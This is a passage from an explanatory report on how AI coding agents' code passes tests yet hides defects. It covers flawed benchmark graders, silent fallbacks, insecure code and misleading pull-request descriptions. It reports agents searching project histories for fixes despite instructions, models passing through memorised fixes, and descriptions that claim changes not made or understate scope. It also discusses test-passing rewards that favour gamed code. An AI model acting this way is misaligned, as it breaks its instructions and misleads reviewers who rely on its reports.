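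The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and no one appears to have repeated the study with 2026 models. The closest alternatives come from companies with products to sell. Cognition, which makes the agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source maintainers define what counts as mergeable in their own projects. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that even the most capable models struggle with the benchmark's tasks, and that its grader has an 81% lower false positive rate than that of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Snorkel AI (2026), which sells data for training and evaluating models, reports a "tasteful solve rate" separately from a basic one. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 18.1% and the open model MiniMax M3 reached 21.1%. Both benchmarks suggest that a gap between passing and mergeable code persists, but their tasks and standards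 differ from METR's, so they cannot show whether the gap has narrowed.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

Graders also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks.

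In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task was to add type information to the diagrams a program draws of code. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, a SymPy pull request fixed three separate problems in one function. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

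METR's evidence seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that the grader had rejected, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue for which it had rejected a valid patch. But OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model often failed, where bad tests are most likely. The 59.4% of audited tasks that it found flawed is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged particular patches, which may have been wrong even if the tests were also flawed. METR's sample was small and not random, so OpenAI's audit is the better evidence of how many tasks are flawed.

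These flaws make the latest scores hard to interpret. The results from Vals AI imply that Claude Opus 5 failed fewer than 20 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 60 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve. A capable model might guess some of the missing details from the project's conventions, or it might have memorized them, because models train on public material that includes these projects and their fixes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the human fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. On one task, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the issue did not call for but that a later version of the software had introduced. A model that has memorized a fix can pass without showing that it would avoid the same mistake in unfamiliar code.

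OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken, and engineers judged 249 broken in a separate review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was unsound and withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

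OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks score, so it has an interest in blaming some failures on the tests. But the examples it published are easy to check because the tasks and their tests are public.

### How both errors occur in one benchmark

OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro and found both overly strict tests and tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named the second fault, low coverage, as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Both faults arise because developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change. Such tests can depend on incidental details of that change and still omit most of the inputs that a different solution might handle wrongly.

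A single test can have both faults. Suppose that the help-desk request became a benchmark task with this grader:

```python
from helpdesk import recent

def test_recent():
    assert recent(["a", "b", "c", "d"], 3) == ["b", "c", "d"]
```

If the task description doesn't give the function's name, a model may write a correct function called `last_messages` that the grader rejects because the test expects a different name. The faulty `messages[-n:]` passes because the test never sets `n` to zero. Accepting any function name would fix only the first error, and the second needs a test for zero.

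The errors push a score in opposite directions and can cancel out. Let q be the share of a model's solutions that are correct, r the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects, and a the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Then

score = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a

In an invented example, a model solves 60 of 100 tasks correctly, and the grader rejects 10% of correct solutions (r = 0.10) and accepts 15% of wrong ones (a = 0.15). The grader therefore accepts 54 correct solutions and 6 wrong ones. The resulting score of 60% matches the model's true success rate, so a benchmark score can be accurate even when a tenth of the accepted solutions are wrong.

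The kind of grading error a study finds depends on which patches or tasks it examines. Wang and colleagues studied patches that had passed, so they could find only wrong code that the grader accepted. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks that a model often failed, so it mostly found correct code that the grader rejected. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier put the benchmark's error rate at 5–10%, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

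### What single-task scoring leaves out

All of these benchmarks give the model one task, score the result and discard the code. In a real project, later changes have to build on that code. A patch that handles one request with a special case may pass every test and still make a later change more likely to break something.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba, was designed to measure this. It uses 100 pairs of versions from the histories of 68 Python projects. On average, 233 days and 71 consecutive commits (recorded changes) separate the two versions in a pair. The agents start from the older version and have up to 20 rounds to make it pass the newer version's tests. In each round, an "architect" agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements in ordinary language, and then a "programmer" agent changes the code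 to meet them. Each later round starts from the code the previous one produced, including any mistakes.

The score for each round is based on the number of tests that pass. If the older version passes 50 tests and the newer one passes 70, code that passes 60 has closed half the gap and scores 0.5. Code that does worse than the starting point receives a negative score, measured against the number of tests that passed at the start, so passing only 40 gives −0.2. The overall result, called EvoScore, is a weighted average of the scores a₁ to a_N from N rounds:

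EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺa_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

All rounds count equally when γ = 1, and later rounds count more when γ is above 1. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in each of three rounds and another scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Both average 0.6 when γ = 1. When γ = 2, the first still averages 0.6, but the second falls to 0.47 because its scores dropped in the later rounds.

The researchers tested 20 models from eight providers. Most models fully completed fewer than half of the tasks. The researchers also counted regressions, in which a change breaks a test that previously passed. EvoScore can hide these because a round that repairs five tests and breaks five others leaves the number of passing tests unchanged. Most models avoided regressions throughout on fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two models, both Claude Opus, did so on more than half. In later rounds, regressions became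 more frequent for 12 of the 20 models, and each regression tended to affect fewer tests for 11 of the 20, though not necessarily the same ones.

Chen, Xu and colleagues also compared the models' successful solutions with the human code. The models' code was shorter, and 15 of the 20 models did better than the human developers on Pylint, a tool that checks conventions such as naming and line length. But all 20 did worse on a maintainability index, a rough measure of how easy code is to change that takes account of how complicated its logic is. The regression counts are more direct evidence of trouble in later changes.

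SWE-CI's regression rates probably overstate what would happen in practice, because neither agent is allowed to run tests and the results arrive only between rounds. An ordinary coding agent can run the existing tests and repair a regression before it submits anything. However, SWE-CI can also miss regressions, because it counts only those that a test detects. It therefore does not measure how often later changes break untested behaviour.

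Newer models are likely to do better. Within each provider's range, every newer model scored higher than its predecessors, and those released in 2026 made the largest gains. The benchmark has also grown since March, from 100 tasks to 226 in the release used by *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026), published in October. Scores on the larger set are not directly comparable with the earlier results on the original 100.

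## Defects that leave code looking correct

Faults that pass a project's tests are usually in code that runs, returns a value of the right type and reads much like an experienced programmer's work. A few kinds recur, and they differ in what triggers them and why ordinary tests miss them.

### What researchers have counted

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence and sorts the reported bugs into six categories. Its revised version covers 126 studies up to June 2026.

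| Category | What it covers | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Wrong output or the wrong feature | 106 |
| Stability | Poor reliability, speed or maintainability | 75 |
| Syntax | Code that breaks the rules of the language | 61 |
| System | Memory, files, databases, configuration, permissions | 37 |
| Test | Faults in the test code itself | 12 |
| Unspecified | Too little detail to classify | 10 |

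The table shows how many studies reported each type of bug, so a study that found one functional bug adds as much as a study that found a thousand. The categories describe a bug's technical form, not how long it stayed hidden. Nearly half of the studies reported syntax errors, which seldom reach users because the program will not start. Logic errors, the most frequently reported functional bugs, can remain in deployed software for years.

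Much of this evidence concerns older models. OpenAI's GPT models appear in 108 of the 126 studies, and the survey's comparison of bugs across successive GPT models ends with GPT-4o, released in 2024. Only three studies examined the coding tool Cursor, and only one examined Claude Code. Half the studies relied on existing datasets such as HumanEval, whose short standalone functions don't involve simultaneous users, large databases or logins. The low count for system bugs may therefore reflect what researchers looked for. Gao and colleagues also excluded studies mainly about security, because other reviews cover them.

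Simple errors may have become rarer as models improved, leaving logic errors more prominent. This trend is uncertain because researchers had studied some models far more than others. If it is real, the bugs that remain are on average harder to notice.

### Wrong assumptions about input

Code often depends on a property of its input that the request doesn't guarantee. In one of the survey's examples, GPT-3.5 had to write a function that checks whether the keys of a dictionary (a Python table of labelled values) are all lower-case or all upper-case text. The function applied a text operation to the keys without checking that they were text, so a numeric key could crash it. Any test in which all the keys are words will pass.

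Unlike a crash, some defects store wrong data without an error message. Suppose a program reads dates with the month first, as Americans write them, and a British customer enters 03/04/2026 for 3 April. The program stores 4 March. It also misreads most of the customer's other dates in the first twelve days of any month, and it rejects those from the 13th onwards because no month has a number above 12. A test with 12/25/2026 passes because its author also assumed the American format.

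If a request does not specify a date format, the model has to pick one, and a programmer reading the code sees a normal way to parse a date. The survey cites a questionnaire in which 34 practitioners and researchers said that most bugs in generated code were easy to identify, except for misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases.

### Errors replaced by a default value

A program that calls another service has to do something when the call fails. It can stop and report the error, or it can carry on with a substitute value. Suppose an online shop lists its prices in dollars, and a coding agent adds this code so that customers can pay in their own currency:

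```python
import requests

def get_rate(source, target):
    try:
        reply = requests.get(RATES_URL, params={"from": source, "to": target}, timeout=2)
        return reply.json()["rate"]
    except Exception:
        return 1.0

def price_in(amount, source, target):
    return round(amount * get_rate(source, target), 2)
```

`get_rate` asks an outside service for the exchange rate. If anything goes wrong, the `except` line catches the error and the function returns 1.0, as though a dollar were worth one yen. The agent also supplies a test, which replaces the real service with a stand-in that always answers 150:

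```python
def test_price_in(requests_mock):
    requests_mock.get(RATES_URL, json={"rate": 150.0})
    assert price_in(80, "USD", "JPY") == 12000
```

The test passes, and the code behaves correctly for months. Then the shop has a busy month and uses up its quota of requests to the exchange-rate service. The service replies with an error message that contains no rate, so looking up `"rate"` fails and the function returns 1.0. An $80 jacket that should cost 12,000 yen now costs 80 yen. If 200 customers in Japan buy one before anyone notices, the shop receives 16,000 yen instead of 2.4 million.

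No alert fires, because the code has turned the error into an ordinary number. The `except` block logs nothing. The checkout page loads, the payment goes through, and the server records a success. Orders go up, which looks like good news, and customers have little reason to complain. The shop may learn of the fault only when an accountant compares the month's sales with its bank balance.

The fault would be even harder to notice with euros. If a euro is worth $1.08, a rate of 1.0 overcharges the customer by 8%, and the price looks plausible. The fault can also occur without a long outage. If one request in 1,000 takes more than two seconds, one order in 1,000 has the wrong price on an ordinary day.

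A more cautious developer might also ask the agent to test what happens when the service is down. The agent could then write a test that requires `get_rate` to return 1.0 in that case. That test passes too, and the tests now run every line of the code, but they require the faulty result. Gao and colleagues report that researchers use the term "silent horror bugs" for cases in which tests pass although the code is wrong. They report that the main cause is faulty assertions, the lines that state the expected result.

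Substitute values are sometimes acceptable. If the service that recommends other products fails, the shop can show an empty list and lose very little. But a substitute rate of 1.0 is a problem because the rest of the program has no way to distinguish it from a real rate. The shop could instead use the last known rate if it is less than a day old, and otherwise refuse the order and alert an engineer.

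Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) give some evidence in *Beyond Functional Correctness* that poor error handling is common in larger AI-written programs. They used Cursor to build ten applications averaging about 17,000 lines each, and judged by hand that 91% of the required functions worked. They then ran two tools that scan code for known bad patterns. Exception-handling issues, duplicated code and overlong functions were among the most frequent findings. The tools do not run the program, so the study does not show how many of these issues would cause a failure.

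### Outdated and invented library calls

A model may write a call to a function that does not exist in the library, or collection of ready-made code, that the program uses. Researchers count this as a form of hallucination, meaning plausible output with no basis in fact. Such a call normally crashes the first time it runs, so any test that reaches it will catch it. It stays hidden if the tests never run that part of the code, such as the part that handles a failed payment.

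A stand-in can also hide the defect. The `requests.get` function has no option called `retries`, but a model might add `retries=3` to the call in the currency example because the name sounds right. Some of Python's standard stand-ins accept any option, so a test that uses one will pass. In the live shop, the same call fails every time, and the `except Exception` block turns each failure into a rate of 1.0.

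Outdated calls that still run tend to go unnoticed longer than calls that crash. For example, `round(2.5)` rounded up to 3 in Python 2 but gives 2 in Python 3, which rounds exact halves to the nearest even number. A model trained on old code may write a scoring rule that assumes halves round up. The error can appear only when a score ends in exactly one half, so tests that use 2.4 and 2.7 pass.

It is unclear how many bugs come from hallucination. According to the survey's abstract, it causes a substantial proportion of them, but according to the body, only a small proportion of the studies explicitly named it as the cause. The second statement is safer because an invented function and a careless mistake can look identical in the finished code.

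### Concurrency faults

An airline's booking code might check whether a flight has a seat left and, if so, book it. This looks correct when read line by line. But if two requests overlap when only one seat is left, the check can pass for both, and the airline then sells the seat twice.

The risk rises with traffic. Suppose 5 milliseconds pass between the check and the booking, and requests for the flight arrive at random. At one request per second, the chance that a second request arrives in that gap is about 0.5%. At 100 requests per second, as when a sale opens, it is about 39%. Even a load test with thousands of simulated customers will miss the fault if each books a different flight.

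The usual fix is to have the database check and book in one indivisible step. Gao and colleagues' survey has no separate category for concurrency faults, so it gives no estimate of how often models produce them.

### Code that is too slow at scale

Some code gives the right answer but takes far too long on large inputs. A simple way to find duplicate customer records is to compare every record with every other, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n records. For 1,000 customers that is about 500,000 comparisons, which a computer making 10 million a second finishes in 0.05 seconds. For a million customers it is about 500 billion, which takes the same computer about 14 hours.

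A test with a few dozen records finishes instantly and checks only the answer, so it misses code that becomes too slow as the data grows. The failure can come long after the last change to the code, when no recent edit explains it. This fault is easier to detect than the one in the currency example because monitoring records slow responses. One study in the survey, by Zhou and colleagues, describes GitHub Copilot suggestions that solved the task but used needlessly complicated or slow methods.

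### Missing permission checks

Ordinary tests do not catch a missing security check. Programmers usually test a feature as a permitted user, who gets the same result with or without the check. To expose the fault, a test must make a forbidden request and check that it is refused.

Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, once let anyone on the network read its error log at a web address without logging in, even though the log could contain sensitive data. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, explains that the old code served the log as a static file, the way a website serves an image. The web server didn't require a login for such files. A test that requests the log and checks its contents would still pass.

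Estimates of how many random tests it takes to expose a fault assume that users trigger it by chance. An attacker searches for the trigger and can then use it as often as they like, so a fault that honest users would almost never trigger can cause failures as soon as the attacker finds it.

### Benchmarks that score function and security together

Early research on the security of generated code measured only security. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce and colleagues (2021) asked Copilot to complete programs where a careless completion would be insecure. About 40% of the results contained vulnerabilities, a figure that the survey still cites. That figure applies to an early version of one tool in situations chosen for their risk, not to code in general. The study also did not test whether the completions worked, so a program that did not work could count as secure.

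*BaxBench* (2025) tests whether AI-generated code is both correct and secure. Each of its 392 tasks asks a model to write the backend of a web application, the part that runs on the server, for one of 28 applications in one of 14 programming frameworks. The code is then checked with functional tests and with attacks that security experts designed. Even the leading models among the 11 tested rarely produced code that was both correct and secure. An undated copy of the *BaxBench* website reports that 62% of the best model's solutions were wrong or insecure, and that on average about half of the correct solutions were insecure. These results are too old to describe the models of late 2026.

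*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from real Python projects in which a developer wrote a feature insecurely and somebody later repaired it. The researchers removed the feature from the insecure version and had an AI agent write a request for it that did not mention the weakness. A second agent then has to rebuild the feature. The project's existing tests, an average of 67 per task, check that the feature works. The tests that came with the security repair, an average of 3.5 per task, check that the old vulnerability has not returned. The researchers checked every security test by hand and rewrote any that would reject a safe solution merely because it differed from the original repair.

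In one task, the agent had to write the function that the web framework Django uses to check passwords. Password checks are deliberately slow, to hinder guessing. Django takes about as long to reject a username that does not exist, so that response times don't reveal which usernames are real. Claude 4 Sonnet's code correctly refused logins to existing accounts that had no usable password, so it would pass a test that checked only for the refusal. But it refused them immediately, and an attacker who timed the refusals could work out which usernames were real and target those people with phishing messages.

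Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the agent framework SWE-agent, produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%, so about 79% of its working solutions had the vulnerability. Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, has since run newer models on a version of the same benchmark.

| Agent and model | Source | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
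|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | Zhao and colleagues | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | Endor Labs, March 2026 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 87% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | Endor Labs, April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | Endor Labs, September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | Endor Labs, September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

The spring figures come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the Astra result comes from Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026). Security has improved a good deal in 2026, but more than half of the best model's working solutions still had the old vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 scored equally well on function, but one scored twice as high as the other on security, so a functional score alone is a poor guide to how safe the code is.

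Small differences in the table mean little because Endor Labs uses a slightly different set of tasks from Zhao and colleagues and has changed its scoring rules over time. Its article on Astra gives Fable 5.1 a secure score of 36.9%, not 37.4%. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that agents write insecure code, although its early results for Claude 4 Sonnet were fairly close to those of Zhao and colleagues.

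Memorization also affects these scores, because the fixes are public. According to Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?*, some agents also searched a project's version history for the fix, despite instructions not to. The company removes solutions it judges to be copied or memorized, which lowered the secure score of Claude Opus 5 from 46.4% to 32.4% and that of Fable 5.1 from 41.3% to 37.4%. Astra's score did not change.

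### Why models write such code

One explanation for code that works but is insecure is that users didn't ask for security. A request for a login function, for example, seldom mentions timing attacks. Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation by telling Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness each task involved. The share of solutions that were both working and secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and the share that worked fell slightly, from 57.0% to 55.4%.

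The agent also had to predict the likely weaknesses itself before it wrote any code. It listed about seven types per task, although most tasks involved only one, and still left out the right one in at least a third of cases. The share of secure solutions rose to 14.5%, but the share of working ones fell to 50.0%. Some solutions became secure, while others that had been both correct and secure stopped working. Missing instructions therefore explain only a small part of this model's failures. The experiment used a single model from 2025, and naming a type of weakness helps less than naming the check the code needs.

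Researchers most often attribute these defects to flawed training code. Models learn from public code, which contains bugs and security holes, and Gao and colleagues note that the bugs in generated code often resemble common human mistakes. OpenAI's 2021 experiments, in which Codex wrote worse code after a buggy prompt, show that a model will imitate faults in its prompt, but not how many defects come from faults in the training data. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once on raw code and once on cleaned code, and compare the results.

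A model also usually cannot observe the running system. It can read the currency code and its tests, but not the shop's quota, its traffic or the usual delay of the rate service. A study by Mathews and colleagues, described in the survey, tested feedback from test runs, which is more limited than access to a live system. A program ran the model's code on test cases and returned the failures for repair. The repairs raised GPT-4's results on separate, private tests by 5% and Llama 3's by 9%, so feedback from running code helps with cases the model has not seen, at least on programming puzzles. The study did not test whether information from a live service would prevent hidden defects.

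The last proposed cause is that training rewards passing tests. Developers train some coding models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many solutions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. If the reward is given for passing a test suite, code that returns 1.0 during an outage earns as much as code that reports the error, as long as no test covers the outage. If a test fails whenever an error goes uncaught, the code that returns 1.0 earns more.

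This argument is plausible, but the benchmark results are only indirect evidence for it. Under SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro produced twice as many working solutions as Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the secure share of comparable working solutions rose by a factor of only 1.3. Zhao and colleagues concluded that current training improves function more than security. But the two models differ in many ways besides their rewards, and not all later models show the same gap. According to Compagna, GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 14 percentage points in function and about the same in security. A proper test would train the same model twice, adding hidden tests for security and for failures of outside services to only one of the rewards.

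### The comparison with human programmers

People make all of these errors too. Programmers swallowed exceptions and forgot permission checks long before language models existed, and a person wrote the original, insecure version of every feature in SusVibes. By the benchmark's standard, those human versions would score 0% on security, well below Fable 5.1.

That comparison is unfair to people because the researchers chose tasks that people had already gotten wrong. Other programmers would avoid some of those mistakes. The agents' failure rates can't be applied to ordinary work for the same reason. Zhao and colleagues warn that about 80% of the working solutions a vibe coder accepts would contain a vulnerability, but this holds only for features as easy to get wrong as the ones they selected. The benchmark contains no features that people wrote securely at the first attempt, so it doesn't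 measure how often agents fail on those.

Santa Molison and colleagues, cited by Kashif and colleagues, compared Python solutions by people and by language models using SonarQube, a tool that scans code for suspicious patterns. The models' code generally contained fewer bugs, and those bugs took less effort to fix, but on harder tasks it sometimes had structural problems that the human code lacked. Such a scanner detects an empty `except` block more easily than a wrong date format or a bug that sells the same seat twice, so the result is weak evidence about hidden defects.

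A fair comparison of people and agents would draw its tasks from ordinary development before anyone knew which of them would go wrong. Both groups would get the same requests, code and tools, and the people would have normal experience for the job. Reviewers who did not know who wrote the code would judge it, using tests for rare inputs, outages, simultaneous users and forbidden requests. The researchers would count defects per finished task, because a count per line would favour whoever wrote more lines, and they would weigh each defect by the harm it could do. They would also follow both groups' code for the same length of time after deployment. Studies of merged code come closer to this in some respects, since they examine real projects over time, but people and agents in those projects rarely work on the same tasks.

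## Edits that mislead the people who read them

Besides reading the code, reviewers usually rely on a change's description, comments, tests, size and shape to work out what it does. An edit is misleading if any of these gives the reader a false idea of what the code does, whatever the cause.

Edits can mislead readers without any intent to deceive. An agent may write the description from its original plan and not update it when the plan changes. A comment may state what the code was meant to do rather than what it does. If an agent writes the tests after the code, it may record whatever the code returns as the expected result. A three-line change also looks safer than a 300-line one, even when half the program depends on those lines.

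### A date format and a shared helper

Suppose a company's invoices show dates as 2026-04-03, and an engineer asks a coding agent to show them as 3 April 2026. One line of the invoice code needs to change. But the project also has a small shared function, `format_date`, that produces the old format for other parts of the program. The agent makes the invoice code use `format_date`, switches that function to the new format and updates its test. It describes the change as "New date style on invoices. Formatting only."

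The reviewer sees this, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one:

```diff
 # invoice.py
-    issued = invoice.date.strftime("%Y-%m-%d")
+    issued = format_date(invoice.date)

 # dates.py
 def format_date(d):
-    return d.strftime("%Y-%m-%d")
+    return f"{d.day} {d:%B %Y}"

 # test_dates.py
 def test_format_date():
-    assert format_date(date(2026, 4, 3)) == "2026-04-03"
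+    assert format_date(date(2026, 4, 3)) == "3 April 2026"
```

The change is short, every line concerns formatting, and all the tests pass. Even the edited test looks normal, since its expected result has to change with the format. The reviewer does not see the code that sends payment reminders, because the agent did not edit it:

```python
# Dates are year-month-day, so text order is date order.
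def is_overdue(invoice, today):
    return format_date(invoice.due) < format_date(today)
```

This function compares dates as text, which works only in the old format. On 3 April, it now compares "31 March 2026" with "3 April 2026" one character at a time. Both begin with 3, but the 1 in "31" sorts after the space that follows "3", so the program treats an invoice due on 31 March as not yet due, and the customer gets no reminder. It treats an invoice due on 20 April as overdue, because 2 sorts before 3, and that customer gets a demand 17 days early. The program shows no error, and the tests for `is_overdue` pass because they use 1 April and 2 April, which still sort correctly.

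Comparing dates as text was a poor choice, but it worked until the agent changed a function nobody had asked it to touch. "Formatting only" accurately described the edited lines, but the edit broke the date comparison. The reviewer could have found the problem by searching the project for other uses of `format_date`.

### How often descriptions and code disagree

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, measured how often agents' descriptions fail to match their changes. They took 23,247 closed pull requests by five coding agents from public GitHub projects and gave each a similarity score between 0 and 1:

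score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The file-type part checks whether the agent changed the kinds of file it mentioned, such as tests or documentation. The task-type part checks whether the wording suits the kind of work, such as a bug fix. The file-type part carries the most weight because it is the easiest to verify. If a description promises new tests and the change contains none, the three parts might score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, for an overall score of 0.59. The researchers counted any pull request below 0.61 as highly inconsistent.

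By this measure, 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, were highly inconsistent. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The researchers also read 974 pull requests, found 432 that were partly or wholly inconsistent, and sorted those by type. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that were not in the code. In another 22.0%, the description understated the scope of the change, for example by saying "Formatting only", and in 18.8% it contained placeholder or boilerplate text.

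Some of the claims about missing changes probably came from unfinished work. If an agent posts its plan as the description and then stops, the description will list changes the agent never made. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a change is not empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

Projects accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Copilot accounts for much of this gap, because it produced 234 of the 406 highly inconsistent pull requests and projects merged only eight of those. For the other four agents combined, the acceptance rates work out to 62% for highly inconsistent pull requests and 82% for the rest. Highly inconsistent pull requests were still less likely to be accepted after the researchers controlled for agent, task type and size of change. This does not show that reviewers rejected the code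 because of its description, since a pull request with missing code deserves rejection anyway.

The highly inconsistent pull requests that projects merged also took longer, averaging 55.8 hours compared with 16.0. A few very slow merges explain part of this difference. The study's breakdown by agent leaves out three of the 115 merged cases, and the remaining 112 average about 34 hours. These 115 merged pull requests could have carried a hidden defect to users under a false description, and they make up about 0.6% of all merged pull requests in the study.

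The researchers tested the score on 600 pull requests they had labelled by hand. Its precision was 0.74, so about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were not clearly inconsistent. Its recall was 0.55, so it missed nearly half of the clearly inconsistent ones. If these rates held for the whole collection, about 550 pull requests, or 2.4%, would be clearly inconsistent. This is a rough estimate because the 600 were not a simple random sample. The score also does not measure whether a statement about behaviour is true. The invoice change would probably score as consistent, since a short description about formatting accompanies a short change to formatting code.

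Other research on the same collection of pull requests found that agents' descriptions were generally consistent with their changes. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. It measured how close each description was to its code, using language models that represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. With one model, the average similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people. With another, it was 0.83 for agents and 0.78 for people.

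These results are compatible with those of Gong and colleagues, because the average can be high even if a small share of descriptions are badly wrong. Ogenrwot and Businge also left out rejected pull requests, which include most of the inconsistent ones. This kind of similarity also mainly reflects a shared topic. When Gong and colleagues tried a comparable measure as a detector, only 8% of the pull requests it flagged in their labelled sample were inconsistent.

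Agents may have more trouble summarising a whole pull request than describing its parts. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents' messages for single commits matched the code better than people's did (0.72 against 0.68). Agents' descriptions of whole pull requests matched the commit messages slightly less well than people's (0.86 against 0.88). The second measure does not include the code, so a false statement in both the commit message and the description would count as a good match.

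### Repairs that change more than they need to

Over-editing means fixing a bug successfully but changing more code than necessary. To measure it, researchers need to know the smallest possible fix. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) therefore planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to repair them. In half of the functions, the correct repair changes a single token (one name, number or symbol).

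The researchers measured the share of a function's tokens that a model changed, then subtracted the share that the smallest fix would change. If a function has 40 tokens, the fix needs to change one, and the model changes ten, the excess is 10/40 − 1/40, or 0.225. Across leading models, the excess averaged 0.195 in repairs that passed the tests, so the models needlessly changed roughly a fifth of each function.

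In one case, changing a single line would have corrected an off-by-one error, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 to check the inputs, convert data types and handle missing values. Both fixes passed the same five tests. Models usually fixed bugs in the limits of a slice, like the one in the help-desk function, but they made more unnecessary changes for these bugs than for any other type.

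Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the 530 most heavily over-edited repairs from five models by pattern, and checked its labels against those of other models. A repair could show more than one pattern.

| What the model did | Share of the 530 repairs |
|---|---|
| Added broad checks or fallback values | 64.2% |
| Solved the task afresh instead of fixing the faulty line | 63.2% |
| Changed the function's outputs, side effects or treatment of its input data | 34.7% |
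| Added features such as plots or reports | 23.6% |
| Added backup resources or fixed data | 3.2% |

The third row is the most worrying for hidden defects. All of these repairs passed their tests, but about a third changed something that other code might depend on, as the change to `format_date` did. The first row includes fallback values, which can hide errors, as the exchange rate of 1.0 did.

Models make fewer unnecessary changes when users ask them to. Adding the words "but keep as much of the original code as possible" lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the pass rate by 2.3 percentage points. But *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that, even when told to change as little as possible, models such as GPT-5.1-Codex passed more than 76% of unit tests while fewer than 45% of their edits were necessary.

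Models also edit code that is already correct. In *PreciseCoder* (2026), three open models of up to 27 billion parameters left correct code unchanged only 31–37% of the time. Training them to make precise edits raised that rate to 47–52% and shortened the average repair from 7–15 lines to about three.

Rewards that depend only on passing tests may be part of the cause. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model with such a reward, and its average excess was 0.189. When they also subtracted points for unnecessary edits, the excess was 0.050 and the model passed slightly more tests.

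All of this evidence comes from debugging exercises, and the functions in the study by Zhu and colleagues average only about ten lines. In real projects, Pham and Ghaleb found that agents' pull requests were about as long as people's, with medians of 90 and 88 changed lines respectively. But agents and people did different mixes of work, and a line count doesn't measure how many of the lines were necessary.

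### Stale comments and renamings

The comment above `is_overdue` was true when it was written, but the agent made it false by editing another file, so the comment doesn't appear in the pull request. Programmers call this a stale comment. Someone who later investigates the incorrect reminders reads that text order matches date order and looks for the fault elsewhere. A new comment can also be wrong from the start. For example, "Return the n most recent messages" would be a natural comment for the help-desk function, but it is false when n is zero.

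A large renaming can hide a small change in behaviour. Suppose an agent renames `active` to `enabled` in 60 places, and in 59 of them only the name changes. The other place is a check that makes a newsletter skip closed accounts. There the agent also drops the `not`, turning `if not user.active` into `if user.enabled`, so the newsletter now goes only to closed accounts.

After reading dozens of identical edits, a reviewer is likely to assume the rest are the same. A mechanical comparison is more reliable than reading. If the reviewer replaces `active` with `enabled` throughout the old code and compares the result with the new code, only the faulty line will differ.

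### Changes that satisfy the tests instead of the request

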